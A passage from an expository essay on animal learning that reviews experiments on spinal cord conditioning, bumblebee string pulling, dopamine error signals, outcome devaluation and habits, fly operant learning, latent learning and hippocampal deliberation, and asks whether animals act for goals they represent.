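The effects also last. *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* (Grau, Hudson and colleagues, 2024) reports that rats that had controlled their shocks relearned the response faster than rats that had never been shocked. The yoked rats failed to learn even when they could control the shocks. As little as six minutes of uncontrollable shocks could block learning a day later. ScienceAlert describes a newer experiment in which researchers swapped the roles of two mice after a day and found that the first mouse had kept its response.

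Critics have replied that this is not true learning, because the cord only strengthens a response it already had and forms no new link. Grau and colleagues answer that most laboratory learning builds on existing tendencies, including when a rat presses a bar for food. Surprisingly, the rats kept their legs raised even after the team removed the part of the cord they had needed for learning. Some of the change had taken place where the nerve meets the muscle.

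Whatever one calls it, the behaviour of these animals came to depend on the relation between what a leg did and what happened next, and hardly anyone would say that a severed cord anticipates a period without shocks. This is strong evidence that learning from results does not require foresight, but weaker evidence about cats in puzzle boxes. The experimenter's shock already lifted the leg, so the cord only had to prolong that movement, whereas Cat 12 had to find the loop.

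### Bumblebees and the coiled string

Intact insects can learn much less natural behavior. In *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling*, Alem, Perry and colleagues (2016) put blue artificial flowers filled with sugar water under a low transparent table, each with a string that stuck out at the edge. A bumblebee could drink only by pulling a flower out by its string. None of 291 untrained bees managed this in a first five-minute attempt. Two out of 110 succeeded on a second attempt, after accidentally moving the string while trying to reach under the table. Alem and colleagues then trained 40 bees by placing the flowers a little further under the table at each stage, and 23 learned to pull the string.

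Twenty-five other bees watched from a small chamber while a trained bee pulled the string ten times, and 15 of them then succeeded with a straight string. To test whether such bees understood what the string was for, Alem and colleagues gave another 27 observers a longer string that lay coiled under the table, so the first few tugs took up the slack and did not move the flower. None of the 27 got the sugar water.

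A bee that understood that the string was attached to the flower should have kept pulling. Alem and colleagues conclude that the observers had learned where to go and had noticed the string, but had to discover pulling by trial and error, with each tug rewarded by the flower coming closer. This is conditioned reinforcement again, because the bees had learned that blue flowers contain sugar, so a blue flower coming closer was itself a reward.

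However, the coiled string also stuck out only half a centimetre, compared with two and a half for the strings used in training, and a bee may find such a short end harder to notice or grip. A separate test with trained bees has a similar weakness. When Alem and colleagues removed the blue disc and left a colourless cap of sugar water on the string, only 2 of 15 newly trained bees got the sugar water. But the bees that failed never began to pull, so they may have needed the blue disc as a target rather than as feedback.

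Bees did better with practice. After 20 successful pulls, 11 of the same 15 bees obtained the colourless cap, and three of eight highly experienced bees solved the coiled string. The string itself may have acquired value, so that the bees no longer needed a reward at every tug to keep pulling, or they may have come to expect the flower. The test can't distinguish these explanations, though Alem and colleagues prefer the first. They also note that long-tailed macaques and wolves have solved coiled-string tasks, so the failure of inexperienced bees does not show how every animal pulls strings.

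### Dopamine and the representation of error

In the 1990s, recordings from dopamine-releasing neurons in monkeys suggested that something in the brain corresponds to prediction errors. The neurons fired in a burst when a monkey received juice it had no reason to expect. Once a light reliably came before the juice, they fired at the light and no longer at the juice. If the juice then failed to come, their firing dipped at the moment it was due. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, describe how a prediction error from computer learning theory matches many features of these bursts. On the standard theory, the dopamine then strengthens or weakens connections in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps to select actions.

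The philosopher Nicholas Shea argued in 2014 that these signals represent error in a full sense. The brain stores an estimate of how much reward is coming, which can be right or wrong. It compares this estimate with the actual reward and uses the resulting dopamine signal to correct the estimate. According to Shea, the best explanation of why this works is that the signal represents the estimate as too low or too high by a certain amount. The signal would then be a representation of another representation, even in an animal that may not know it has representations.

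If Shea is right, learning from results already involves much of what Bickhard asked for, a system that detects its own errors from within. But simpler readings seem to fit the same facts. The signal might mean only that there was more juice than usual for this situation, which is a fact about the juice, not about an estimate. Or it might not describe anything and simply raise a stored value by the right amount, much as an operator adds a bead. Shea's reading is supported by the fact that the size of the signal depends on the estimate as well as the juice. Whether that is enough depends on what one thinks a signal must do to count as representing something.

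Shah and Gurney also raise an empirical doubt, based on work by Peter Redgrave and others, who argue that the fastest dopamine signals come before the brain can have judged how good an event was. On that view, the signal marks only that something striking and unexpected has happened, and it leads the animal to repeat whatever it was just doing, even if the event has no biological value.

Even if Shea's argument is right, it would not show that the cat represents the fish. An error of 0.64 on the third escape means that the result was better than the stored value by 0.64, and the error would be the same if the reward were milk.

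### Explaining purposes and explaining them away

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought it was a mistake to conclude, as some people do, that the cat has no purpose because a score and a rule for updating it fully explain its behaviour. In his 1975 essay *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*, he argued that any theory of intelligent or purposeful behaviour must at some point explain it by processes that are neither intelligent nor purposeful. A theory that explained the cat's cleverness by a clever part inside the cat would still have to explain that part's cleverness. The law of effect avoids this problem because it needs only variation and a blind process that keeps what works. Natural selection explains wings in the same way, and people still accept that wings are for flying.

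On this view, a successful mechanical explanation of purpose explains what purposes are made of. Hull had thought much the same. He believed that an animal that can reach its ends despite obstacles has a genuine freedom, fully compatible with determinism. Dennett thought the law of effect was not enough as the behaviourists had stated it, with external rewards as the only means of selection. He suggested that some animals also generate possible actions internally and select among them before they act.

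Dennett's argument removes an objection to crediting the cat with a purpose, but it gives no reason to do so. The beads in MENACE change by the same kind of process, and few people would say that the matchboxes want to win. The law of effect applies both to learners whose mechanism amounts to a purpose and to those whose mechanism does not, so something else has to distinguish them.

### Whether animals really learn this way

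An animal has to produce an act before that act can gain value. Stafford, Thirkettle and colleagues (2012), in *A Novel Task for the Investigation of Action Acquisition*, point out that theories of this kind take the list of possible acts as given. Michie gave MENACE a colour for every legal move, but Cat 12 had to isolate "claw at the loop" from a continuous flow of pawing, twisting and leaning. Stafford and colleagues studied this stage by having people move a joystick, and rats a hanging lever, until they hit on an unmarked position that set off a signal. Both gradually refined their wandering movements into a direct one. People whose first five attempts varied more tended to do better on the next five, so variation seems to help learning in a way that the update rule does not explain.

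More generally, many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Falling escape times could result from Hull's competing tendencies, a stored value, the stored moves of Lewis's model cats or a vivid expectation of fish. Enquist and colleagues show that associative learning can produce self-control, which removes a reason for thinking that self-control requires foresight but does not show that a patient chimpanzee lacks it. Morgan's Canon was limited in the same way, since it gave a reason not to infer a higher faculty but could not show that the animal lacked one.

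Daw and colleagues think that brains use both methods. One system relies on stored values, which are quick to use but slow to change. The other works out what an action will lead to and how much the animal wants that result now. The brain follows whichever estimate is more reliable at the time. The two systems can lead to the same action for years, but they differ when the fish loses its appeal, because the stored value of clawing at the loop does not change until the cat has clawed its way to the fish again.

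## Testing whether an animal acts for an expected outcome

Most experiments that make an outcome unappealing have used rats that press levers for food, and the results are the best evidence so far that some animals act for an outcome they expect.

### The belief and desire criteria

The British psychologists Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defended a strict standard they had proposed five years earlier. They held that researchers should explain an animal's action by what it believes and wants only if experiments show that the action depends on both. *GOALIATH*, a paper on theories of goal-directed behaviour, calls these two requirements the belief criterion and the desire criterion. An action meets the belief criterion if it depends on the animal's knowledge that the action brings about the outcome. It meets the desire criterion if it also depends on the animal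 wanting that outcome now.

To meet both criteria, a cat pulling a loop would have to know that pulling leads to fish, and to want fish. If either the knowledge or the desire changed, the cat should stop pulling because it has put the two together, without needing more pulls to learn that pulling is no longer worthwhile. "Belief" and "desire" don't imply here that the cat is conscious of anything. But a cat that met both criteria would have a represented goal, since some state inside it would have to stand for the fish.

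Heyes and Dickinson set a strict standard because it is so easy to explain behaviour by belief and desire. People can even explain this way why a sunflower turns towards the light or a mimosa folds its leaves at a touch. Heyes and Dickinson thought nobody would find such explanations credible as literal claims until someone specified the conditions that would rule one out.

### Chicks that had to walk away from their food

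Walking up to food may not meet the belief criterion, even though it looks like an obvious case of acting for an outcome. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested 40 hungry young chicks in a narrow runway with a familiar food cup. Photocells tracked each chick, and a motor moved the cup in whichever direction the chick moved.

For half the chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as far. If a chick started at a distance *d* from the cup and walked a distance *x* towards it, the gap grew to *d* + *x*. If it walked the same distance away, the gap shrank to *d* − *x*. A chick that started 7.6 centimetres from the food therefore had to walk 7.6 centimetres away from it to eat. For the other chicks, the cup moved only half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking towards it for twice the usual distance.

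Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the food. For half of each group only the cup moved, and for the rest everything the chick could see moved with it. The chicks that had to walk farther reached the food on 99 per cent of trials when the cup moved alone and on 94 per cent when everything moved. The chicks that had to walk away from the cup succeeded on 35 and 22 per cent, respectively. Many of them ran after the cup and drove it down the runway. When Hershberger turned the motor off, every group succeeded on at least 96 per cent of trials, so the chicks were still hungry and could find the cup.

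Heyes and Dickinson took this as evidence that a chick's approach to food isn't based on knowledge of what approaching does. If it were, the chicks should have stopped once approaching drove the food away. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that a chick might well go on believing that approaching works if it still eats on about 30 per cent of trials.

Heyes and Dickinson replied with the record of a single pigeon. A visual signal had always come before food, so the pigeon pecked at it. The experimenters then made pecking cancel the food. The pigeon gradually stopped pecking, which brought the food back, and then it started pecking again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. So food that the pigeon got by not pecking made it peck again, which makes no sense if it pecked because it believed that pecking produced food.

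This reply works for the pigeon, but it fits the chicks less clearly. When only the cup moved, nine of the ten chicks that had to walk away from it at some point succeeded four times in a row from the farthest start, more than half a metre from the cup. They walked to a piece of glitter tape that marked where they and the cup would meet, then turned and ate. As they got better at this, they began to turn too early, which sent the cup away again. Hershberger describes chicks strolling off and pecking at the wall, then turning suddenly to lunge at the cup as if it were prey.

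Another chick, for which everything moved, learned to sidestep with its face to the wall until the tape was in front of it. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. But if it lowered its head too soon, it chased the cup like the others. Some chicks seem to have been able to learn a movement that led to food, but the sight of the cup kept interfering.

Hershberger used Powers's control theory to explain the results. He thought that a chick intends to see the cup loom larger, and that its legs automatically reduce the difference between what it sees and what it intends to see. The moving cup reversed the effect of each step, so every correction increased the error, as in a thermostat wired to heat a room that is already too warm. On this reading, the chick has a goal but doesn't know how its movements serve that goal. Heyes and Dickinson could accept this, because having a goal in the feedback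 theorists' sense is not enough to meet the belief criterion.

### Outcome devaluation

Lever pressing is a better candidate, because a rat has to learn that levers are connected with food. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind that they didn't have to press for. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in another.

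Next, Adams and Dickinson made the experimental group averse to the food they had earned by pressing, and the control group averse to the free food. Experimenters usually create such an aversion by letting a rat eat the food and then injecting the rat with lithium chloride, which makes it ill.

Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced food. The rats that had come to dislike the earned food pressed less than those that had come to dislike the free food. Later tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong, so the relevant difference was whether the disliked food had come from the lever.

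The last stage has to be unrewarded. If the lever still delivered pellets, a rat could press it, taste a pellet and dislike it, and that bad result would weaken even a habit that involved no expectation. *Stimulus control of habits* (2023) reports that rats with an aversion to sugar pellets pressed as often as other rats while no pellets came, but pressed less once pressing produced pellets again. If the experimenters had run only the rewarded test, they might have concluded that these rats were acting for an expected outcome.

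Pressing declines in both groups because neither gets any food, so the lack of food can't explain the difference between them. A stored value for pressing can't explain it either, because illness in the absence of the lever would leave that value unchanged.

The neuroscientist Balleine, in *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, describes a version of the test whose result is harder to explain in other ways. A rat learns two actions, such as pressing a lever for pellets and pulling a chain for sugar solution. The experimenter then devalues one of the foods by pairing it with illness and lets the rat choose between the actions. Rats cut back on the action that used to produce the devalued food. If the illness had merely made them sluggish or made them dislike the box, they should have cut back on both.

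These rats had evidently learned something about the food itself, which the law of effect does not allow for. Bouton (2021) concludes in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that such a rat has learned that pressing produces the pellet, and presses only if it currently values pellets.

### How actions become habits

Rats that practise for long enough may stop passing this test. In 1982 Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. An aversion to the food reduced pressing in the first group, but the rats with more practice pressed as much as their controls did. Such rats press out of habit, and will go on working for pellets that they would refuse to eat.

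Practice may cause habits only indirectly. In 1985 Dickinson argued that a well-practised rat presses at such a steady rate that it no longer experiences any link between how much it presses and how much food it gets. Some reward schedules weaken this link from the start. If every twentieth press earns a pellet, a rat that goes from 20 to 40 presses a minute doubles its pellets from one to two a minute. If a pellet instead becomes available about once a minute and the next press collects it, the rat gets roughly one pellet a minute at either rate. Habits develop faster on the second kind of schedule, as Dickinson's theory predicts.

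Bouton points out that surprisingly few experiments have tested whether this is why practice produces habits. The theory doesn't obviously explain one of his own group's results. Their rats could earn pellets only during a 30-second tone. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less if they no longer liked the pellets. With the more usual method, where presses can earn a reward throughout a long session, about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to create a habit.

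These rats had earned pellets during only about half of the tones. When the experimenters arranged for every tone to bring at least one pellet, pressing did become a habit, although the total number of rewarded presses was the same. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing when the reward is predictable. But when the signal was the lever itself sliding into the box, the rats formed habits whether or not every signal led to food.

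A habit doesn't seem to erase what the rat knew before. Bouton's group made habitual pressing sensitive to the outcome again by moving the rats to a different box or giving them unexpected rewards. Balleine describes more direct evidence from the brain's striatum. When experimenters temporarily shut down its outer part, well-trained rats act on the outcome's value again, and when they shut down an inner part, newly trained rats behave as if from habit. This suggests that both kinds of control are present and compete.

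Researchers have found it much harder to turn actions into habits in people than in rats. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues found that extra training made adults less sensitive to a devalued outcome, as it does in rats. But in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which longer training did not have this effect.

The type of training may matter too. In one experiment with preschool children, two actions played different video clips. After tiring of one clip, children who had practised the actions separately still chose both actions equally, but children who had practised choosing between them switched to the action that played the other clip. None of this shows that adults lack habits, because a few days of pressing buttons is little practice compared with years of locking the same front door, and people in an experiment probably think about what they are doing.

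### Contingency degradation

Outcome devaluation changes what the animal wants. Contingency degradation instead changes whether the action makes any difference to getting it. The relevant quantity is

Δ*P* = *P*(outcome given action) − *P*(outcome given no action).

Suppose an experimenter divides a session into seconds. At first, the rat has a 0.05 chance of getting a pellet in each second when it presses the lever, and no chance in a second when it doesn't. Δ*P*, the difference between the two chances, is 0.05 − 0, or 0.05. The experimenter then adds free pellets, so that the rat also has a 0.05 chance of getting one in each second without a press. Δ*P* is now 0.05 − 0.05, or 0.

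A rat that pressed in 1,000 of the 3,600 seconds in an hour would get about 50 pellets before the change and about 180 after it. After the change, it would also get about 180 if it never pressed. Rats reduce their pressing in such conditions. If the free pellets become more likely still, Δ*P* is negative and pressing reduces the food the rat gets, as approaching the cup did for Hershberger's chicks. According to Balleine, this should reduce pressing even faster, and experiments in which pressing cancels the food support this prediction.

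A press still brings a pellet one time in twenty, so the stored value of pressing should not change. But a rat that relied on stored values might press less anyway. The free pellets would raise the value of whatever else it was doing when they arrived, such as grooming or sniffing at the food tray, and these acts would start to compete with pressing. The extra food might also make the rat less hungry.

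Experimenters can deal with both problems by using two actions that earn different foods and giving only one of them for free. Rats then cut back on the action that earns the free food and keep up the other. A rat that stored only amounts of reward would have no reason to treat the two actions differently, so this selective effect is much better evidence for the belief criterion than a simple decline in pressing. The same kind of change also affects people's judgements of whether an action causes an outcome.

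### Incentive learning

An animal may not know that its own wants have changed. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, hungry rats learned to press a lever for food pellets. In a later test without rewards, well-fed rats pressed as much as hungry ones unless they had already eaten the pellets while well fed. Apparently they had to learn that pellets are less attractive on a full stomach before being full could affect their pressing. Psychologists call this incentive learning.

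*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in a single session and then had an injection that made them ill. Only the rats that tasted the solution again before the test pressed less. If the sugar had just become a sign of illness, the first experience should have been enough to reduce pressing in all the rats. The others seem to have kept working for a drink they did not yet know they disliked.

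Robert Rescorla got a different result in the 1990s. After a food had been paired with illness once, his rats cut back on the action that had earned it, even though they had not tasted the food again. Balleine and colleagues thought the difference might be due to how close the action was to the reward. Rescorla's rats could get at the food directly, whereas the rats in the earlier experiments also had to push open a panel after pressing the lever.

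To test this, they trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse, for sugar solution. Half the rats received the injection straight afterwards and the other half six hours later, when it should not put them off the drink. In the unrewarded test the next day, the rats injected straight away performed less of the action that came just before the reward, but no less of the earlier action. In a second experiment, where every rat was injected straight away, tasting the solution again reduced the earlier action but not the later one.

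Balleine and colleagues conclude that the animal's experience of the outcome's value controls the earlier action, whereas a Pavlovian process influences the later one. In a Pavlovian process, the animal responds to signs of food regardless of what the response achieves, like the pigeon that kept pecking even though its pecks prevented it from getting food. If Balleine and colleagues are right, a decline in the last action before the food is weaker evidence of a desire than a decline in an action several steps earlier.

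### Flies that search for a way to turn off the heat

Fruit flies have far smaller brains than rats, but they too can learn by trial and error which of their movements has a useful effect. *Flexibility in a Single Behavioral Variable of Drosophila* (Heisenberg, Wolf and Brembs, 2001) describes experiments on a fly attached to a meter. The fly can beat its wings but not turn, and the meter measures how hard it tries to turn left or right. A computer heats the fly whenever it tries to turn in one direction, say right. Within seconds the fly starts to avoid right turns, and after a few minutes of training it keeps avoiding them even when the heat stays off. This is unlikely to be a ready-made response to heat, because in nature a fly could never permanently escape a hot place by turning continuously to one side.

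In another arrangement, the fly's movements rotate a patterned drum around it. The experimenter can let the fly control the drum with its turning force, thrust, legs or abdomen. The fly tries different movements until one steadies the drum. It has an inborn tendency to try turning first, so its search isn't entirely random. If the experimenter switches the drum from thrust to turning, the fly regains control in less than a fifth of a second, but it takes several seconds after the opposite switch.

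Heisenberg and colleagues explain this search by a simple rule. The fly continues any behaviour that reduces the deviation from the desired state and abandons any that increases it. The rule is close to Powers's account of *E. coli*, and it doesn't require the fly to expect anything.

The flies also overcame a reversal like the one that most of Hershberger's chicks failed to master. Tethered flies tend to head towards a black stripe, so the experimenters reversed the way the stripe moved when a fly turned. At first, each attempt to bring the stripe to the front drove it faster towards the back, but within 45 minutes every fly had learned to hold it in front. The comparison isn't quite fair to the chicks, which had at most 100 minutes of practice, in short trials over ten days. Even so, it would be rash to rank animals' understanding of their actions by this kind of test.

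In a 2024 history of the heat experiments, Brembs reports that the learning seems to happen in certain motor neurons that steer the wings, and that it depends on two genes being active together there. These neurons are in the fly's nerve cord, outside its brain. If this is right, the heat may simply change how readily the fly turns each way, much as shocks changed the leg position of Horridge's headless insects.

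A fly can learn something more flexible when a signal also predicts the heat. In one version of the experiment, the direction in which the fly tries to turn controls both the heat and the colour of the light. These flies learn which colour goes with heat, and can then avoid that colour using a behaviour they did not train with. Mutants that are poor at Pavlovian learning do badly when there are colours to learn, but do well when only their own turning predicts the heat.

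Heisenberg later distinguished outcome learning, in which the results of an action change how the fly behaves in future, from outcome expectation, in which the fly selects an action for its likely result. He thought that flies have both, and that outcome learning adjusts their expectations. The heat experiments are good evidence of outcome learning, but a changed tendency to turn would be enough to explain the results without outcome expectation.

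Bertram Gerber and Thomas Hendel found better evidence of expectation in fly larvae in 2006. They trained larvae to associate an odour with sugar and then tested them on different surfaces. The larvae crawled towards the odour if the surface had no sugar, but not if it had as much sugar as in training. Larvae that had learned to associate an odour with a bitter taste avoided it only if the surface was bitter, which gave them something to escape. The larvae seemed to follow or avoid a learned odour only when they stood to gain by doing so.

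In 2015, Michael Schleyer, Gerber and colleagues found that larvae trained with sugar still followed the odour on a surface with an amino acid that they also find rewarding. This suggests that larvae remember which reward came with the odour as well as how good it was, and that sugar on the surface doesn't simply stop them from searching for any reward. The result is about as close as the fly work comes to the devaluation experiments with rats, though the larvae had learned what an odour goes with rather than what their own actions produce.

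### Expected rewards and goal directions in the fly brain

Adult flies also learn how much reward to expect. In *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila*, Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues (2022) let single flies choose between two odours in a Y-shaped arena. They rewarded some choices by activating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons with light, and changed the odds of reward every 80 trials. The flies divided their choices roughly in proportion to the rewards they had received from each odour, and rewards from as many as 15 trials back affected what they chose.

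Rajagopalan and colleagues then activated dopamine-releasing neurons directly, bypassing the step at which the brain takes the expected reward into account. The flies no longer divided their choices in this way. So the fly brain seems to compare the reward with an expectation when it learns. But this expectation, like the stored values of the puzzle-box cat, need only be of an amount of reward.

In 2024 Peter Mussells Pires, Gaby Maimon and colleagues described neurons in flies, called FC2 cells, whose activity follows the direction a walking fly is trying to go, even when it is facing another way. Other neurons compare this direction with the one the fly is facing and produce a signal to turn. When the researchers activated selected FC2 cells with light, they could choose the direction in which the flies walked.

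This is a represented goal in a fairly strong sense, because an internal state stands for a direction and guides the fly before it is facing that way, and altering that state changes the fly's course. But the goal is a direction, not an outcome such as food or escape from heat. Experiments with heat have shown that flies can learn to prefer some directions over others, and that this learning requires the neurons that track which way they are facing. A fly could keep to a learned direction without expecting to find cooler air there.

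### What the tests can miss

Heyes and Dickinson's criteria go together, but brain damage can impair the ability behind one and spare the ability behind the other. *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making*, a review of the rat experiments, reports that damage to the insular cortex makes rats insensitive to outcome devaluation but not to contingency degradation. Damage to several other regions has the opposite effect. In one experiment, adolescent rats cut back on pressing for a devalued food but not when free food made pressing pointless. An experimenter who had used only one of the tests would have classed these rats as goal-directed or habitual depending on which test it was.

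Passing the devaluation test doesn't require planning either. Shea, Krug and Tobler (2008), in *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making*, list three conditions for goal-directed choice: the animal represents the outcome as it acts, knows how its actions are causally related to outcomes, and chooses by how much it values them. They count sensitivity to devaluation as evidence that the animal represents the outcome and that the outcome's value affects its choice, but they look for other evidence that it knows the causal structure of its situation.

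A rat could pass the test by storing a prediction of each action's result and looking up how much it currently wants that result. Suppose it has stored that pressing the lever yields 0.9 of a pellet on average. While a pellet is worth 1 to the rat, pressing is worth 0.9. If the rat becomes ill and a pellet is then worth −1, the value of pressing falls to −0.9 before the rat presses again.

In 1993 the computer scientist Peter Dayan proposed a method, now called the successor representation, that works in much this way over long sequences. It stores which situations usually follow the present one, but not the steps between them. A learner using it can therefore respond at once when an outcome loses its value, but goes wrong if a step in the middle of the sequence changes. An animal that learned like this would still have a represented goal, because its stored predictions would be about pellets,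 not just amounts of reward.

Failing a test is even harder to interpret. Heyes and Dickinson admitted that an animal's behaviour may stay the same because the experimenter has changed the wrong thing. In their example, a rat that works for sugar solution while hungry may not change its behaviour when it becomes thirsty, but only because it has never drunk the solution while thirsty and doesn't know what it would be worth. The same rat would pass with more experience. Failure may also be specific to one action in one place, as it was for Bouton's rats, whose habits weakened in a different box.

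The puzzle-box cat would be hard to test for the same reason. An experimenter could let a practised cat eat fish, make it ill, and return it to the box with no fish outside. If it pulled the loop less than a cat that had developed an aversion to some other food, that would be good evidence that it had been pulling to get fish. But a cat that mainly wanted to get out, as Thorndike's seemed to, might keep pulling as much as before. The experimenter might then mistake its behaviour for habit, when the cat was pulling to escape, an outcome the experimenter had not devalued.

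## Planning and trial and error compared

A cat that pulled the loop in order to get out would have a goal, but it might not have planned its escape. Planning means choosing an action by first using a model of the world to work out its likely results. The model can be crude, but it has to include some information about what leads to what.

Someone who comes home in the dark with twenty identical keys wants to get in and knows what would count as success. They have no reason to pick one key over another, so they try them one at a time, and each wrong key looks much like one of the cat's useless bites. If the right key were labelled, they would use it first. They would want to get in just as much as before, but they would know more about the keys.

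Planning requires a represented goal, because an animal can't choose an action for its likely results unless something inside it stands for those results. But an animal can have a goal without planning, because it can want an outcome and still have to find the way to it by trial and error.

### Dennett's creatures

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett sorted creatures by where they do their testing. Darwinian creatures have fixed designs, which natural selection tests by killing off the bad ones. Skinnerian creatures, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, try acts in the world and repeat the ones that succeed, which works well unless an early mistake is fatal. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, first try out acts in an inner model of the world, so that their "hypotheses die in their stead", a remark of Dennett's quoted in *New Caledonian Crows Use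 Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* (Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues, 2019). Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also think with tools they get from their culture, such as words.

In this scheme, planning is a kind of trial and error done in the head, so the two differ less than they first appear to. Planning fails when the animal can't predict what its actions will do. A cat in its first puzzle box has no way of knowing that a wire loop works a bolt. Even a Popperian cat would have to claw and bite as a Skinnerian one does, because its inner model would predict the result wrongly or not at all. The labels therefore fit processes better than whole animals, since the same cat might plan its way round a garden and still have to fumble with a latch.

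### Learning a maze without food

An animal can plan only with information it already has, so it matters whether animals learn about their surroundings without being rewarded. Tolman and Charles Honzik tested this in 1930 with three groups of rats in a maze with 14 choice points. Only one sequence of alleys led from the start to the goal box, and Tolman and Honzik counted each entry into a dead end as an error (Blaisdell, 2008, *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*).

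One group of rats found food in the goal box every day for 17 days. Another group never found any, and the experimenters took them out when they reached the end. The third group found nothing for ten days and then found food from day 11 on.

The regularly fed rats made steadily fewer errors, while the rats that never got food improved only a little. The third group did no better than the unfed rats until day 11, but on day 12, after a single meal in the maze, its errors dropped to about the level of the rats that had eaten there all along. According to Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, it seems to have made slightly fewer errors than they did over the last week. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the rats had learned something that did not show in their behaviour until they had a reason to use it.

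A learner that relies on stored values should not improve so suddenly. Without food, every turn keeps a value of 0. The meal on day 11 would raise the value of the last turn, the next day's trip would raise the value of the turn before it, and so on back through the maze. At one trip a day, the value of the first of the 14 turns would stay at 0 until day 24, a week after the experiment ended.

The ten unrewarded trips must account for the rats' sudden improvement once they were fed. Blaisdell raises the possibility that the new food quickly retrained them in the ordinary way, and a learner could improve faster if a reward strengthened every choice along the route at once, as in Michie's matchboxes. But then the regularly fed rats should have improved just as suddenly after their first meal, and they took many days.

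The rats may have had a small reward, though, such as being lifted out of the maze. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and criticized the common claim that these experiments prove that learning needs no reinforcement. Jonson (1957), in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, tested another explanation, in which rats grow tired of dead ends and get the most practice on the true path, because every completed trip covers all of it. Either idea could explain how the rats learned the way, but neither explains very well why they kept going into dead ends until they had eaten.

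Tolman concluded that the rats had a "cognitive map" of the maze, but even if they did, they may not have used it to plan. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) models latent learning with Dayan's method, which stores where each place usually leads. When food appears at the end, every place on the way to it gains value at once, without the rat having to work through the route. According to the same paper, what rats do during the unrewarded days strongly affects how fast they learn later, so walking about in a maze does not automatically give them a complete map of it.

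Tolman's best-known evidence that rats can reason with a mental map is also shaky. In 1946 he and two colleagues trained 56 rats to reach food by a winding path, then blocked the path and offered a fan of straight alleys. More rats took an alley pointing towards the food than any other. But the only light in the room was a lamp behind the food, so the rats may have been heading for that. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that the result replicates poorly and found little evidence that rats take shortcuts in this maze.

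### Rats that pause at a choice point

Guthrie complained that Tolman's theory left the rat "buried in thought" at each choice point, since knowing the layout of a maze doesn't by itself make an animal move. Rats do sometimes look as if they are thinking at choice points. In one of Tolman's experiments, a black door led to a reward and a white door to an empty room, and rats that were learning the difference turned their heads from one door to the other before choosing. Psychologists named this behavior vicarious trial and error because they thought the rat was sampling each option without taking it.

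*The hippocampus and exploration* describes Tolman's three phases. At first the rat chooses more or less at random and doesn't pause. Then it pauses often, and its choices improve. Once it chooses correctly nearly every time, the pauses stop. They come back if the experimenter changes which choice earns the reward. In a *Corrigendum* to their study of rats facing two choices in a row, Hasz and Redish (2018) report that the rats paused less often at the first choice as they repeated it, and more often at the second only after the first had led somewhere unexpected.

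Head movements alone are weak evidence of deliberation, because a rat might just be looking at the doors. Recordings from the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, are more informative. Many of its neurons are place cells, each of which fires mainly when the rat is in one part of its surroundings. Researchers can use the pattern of firing to reconstruct the location it represents, which is not always where the rat is. Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, found that when rats were deciding at a fork, the reconstructed location swept ahead of them, first down one path and then down the other.

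Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found an even more regular pattern, in which the activity alternated between two upcoming paths about eight times a second. The alternation became stronger as the rats neared the fork, but Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths* reports that it didn't seem to control directly which path they took. In a 2015 experiment by Andrew Wikenheiser and David Redish, however, the activity predicted which goal the rat would choose and reached further ahead on longer trips, according to Simply Psychology's *Latent Learning*.

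Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, gave rats a task in which the location of the reward kept changing. Healthy rats paused more before they had found the new location than afterwards. Rats with a damaged hippocampus did not show this difference and chose less accurately.

This is good evidence that a rat's brain represents paths the rat has not yet taken, which is part of what planning requires. It is weaker evidence that the rat compares what lies at the end of each path and chooses accordingly. The alternation could keep several options available while something else determines the choice.

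### Köhler's apes and Epstein's pigeons

The German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler thought he could see planning in chimpanzees without recording from their brains. While stranded on Tenerife during the First World War, he hung bananas out of their reach and left boxes and sticks nearby. The University of Basel's *A Rats' Map and Banana Fantasies* describes how a chimpanzee called Sultan jumped at a banana several times and failed to reach it. Sultan then sat still for a while before dragging a box underneath, climbing onto it, putting a second box on top and getting the fruit. Köhler called such sudden solutions insight.

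Sultan also joined two short sticks to reach a banana outside his cage, but by Köhler's own account he did this only after about an hour of failure. He had given up and was playing with the sticks when he happened to hold them end to end. He pushed one into the other and ran straight to the bars. He seems to have discovered by accident that the sticks fitted together, and to have known immediately how to use a longer one. Counting this as only trial and error or only planning would be misleading.

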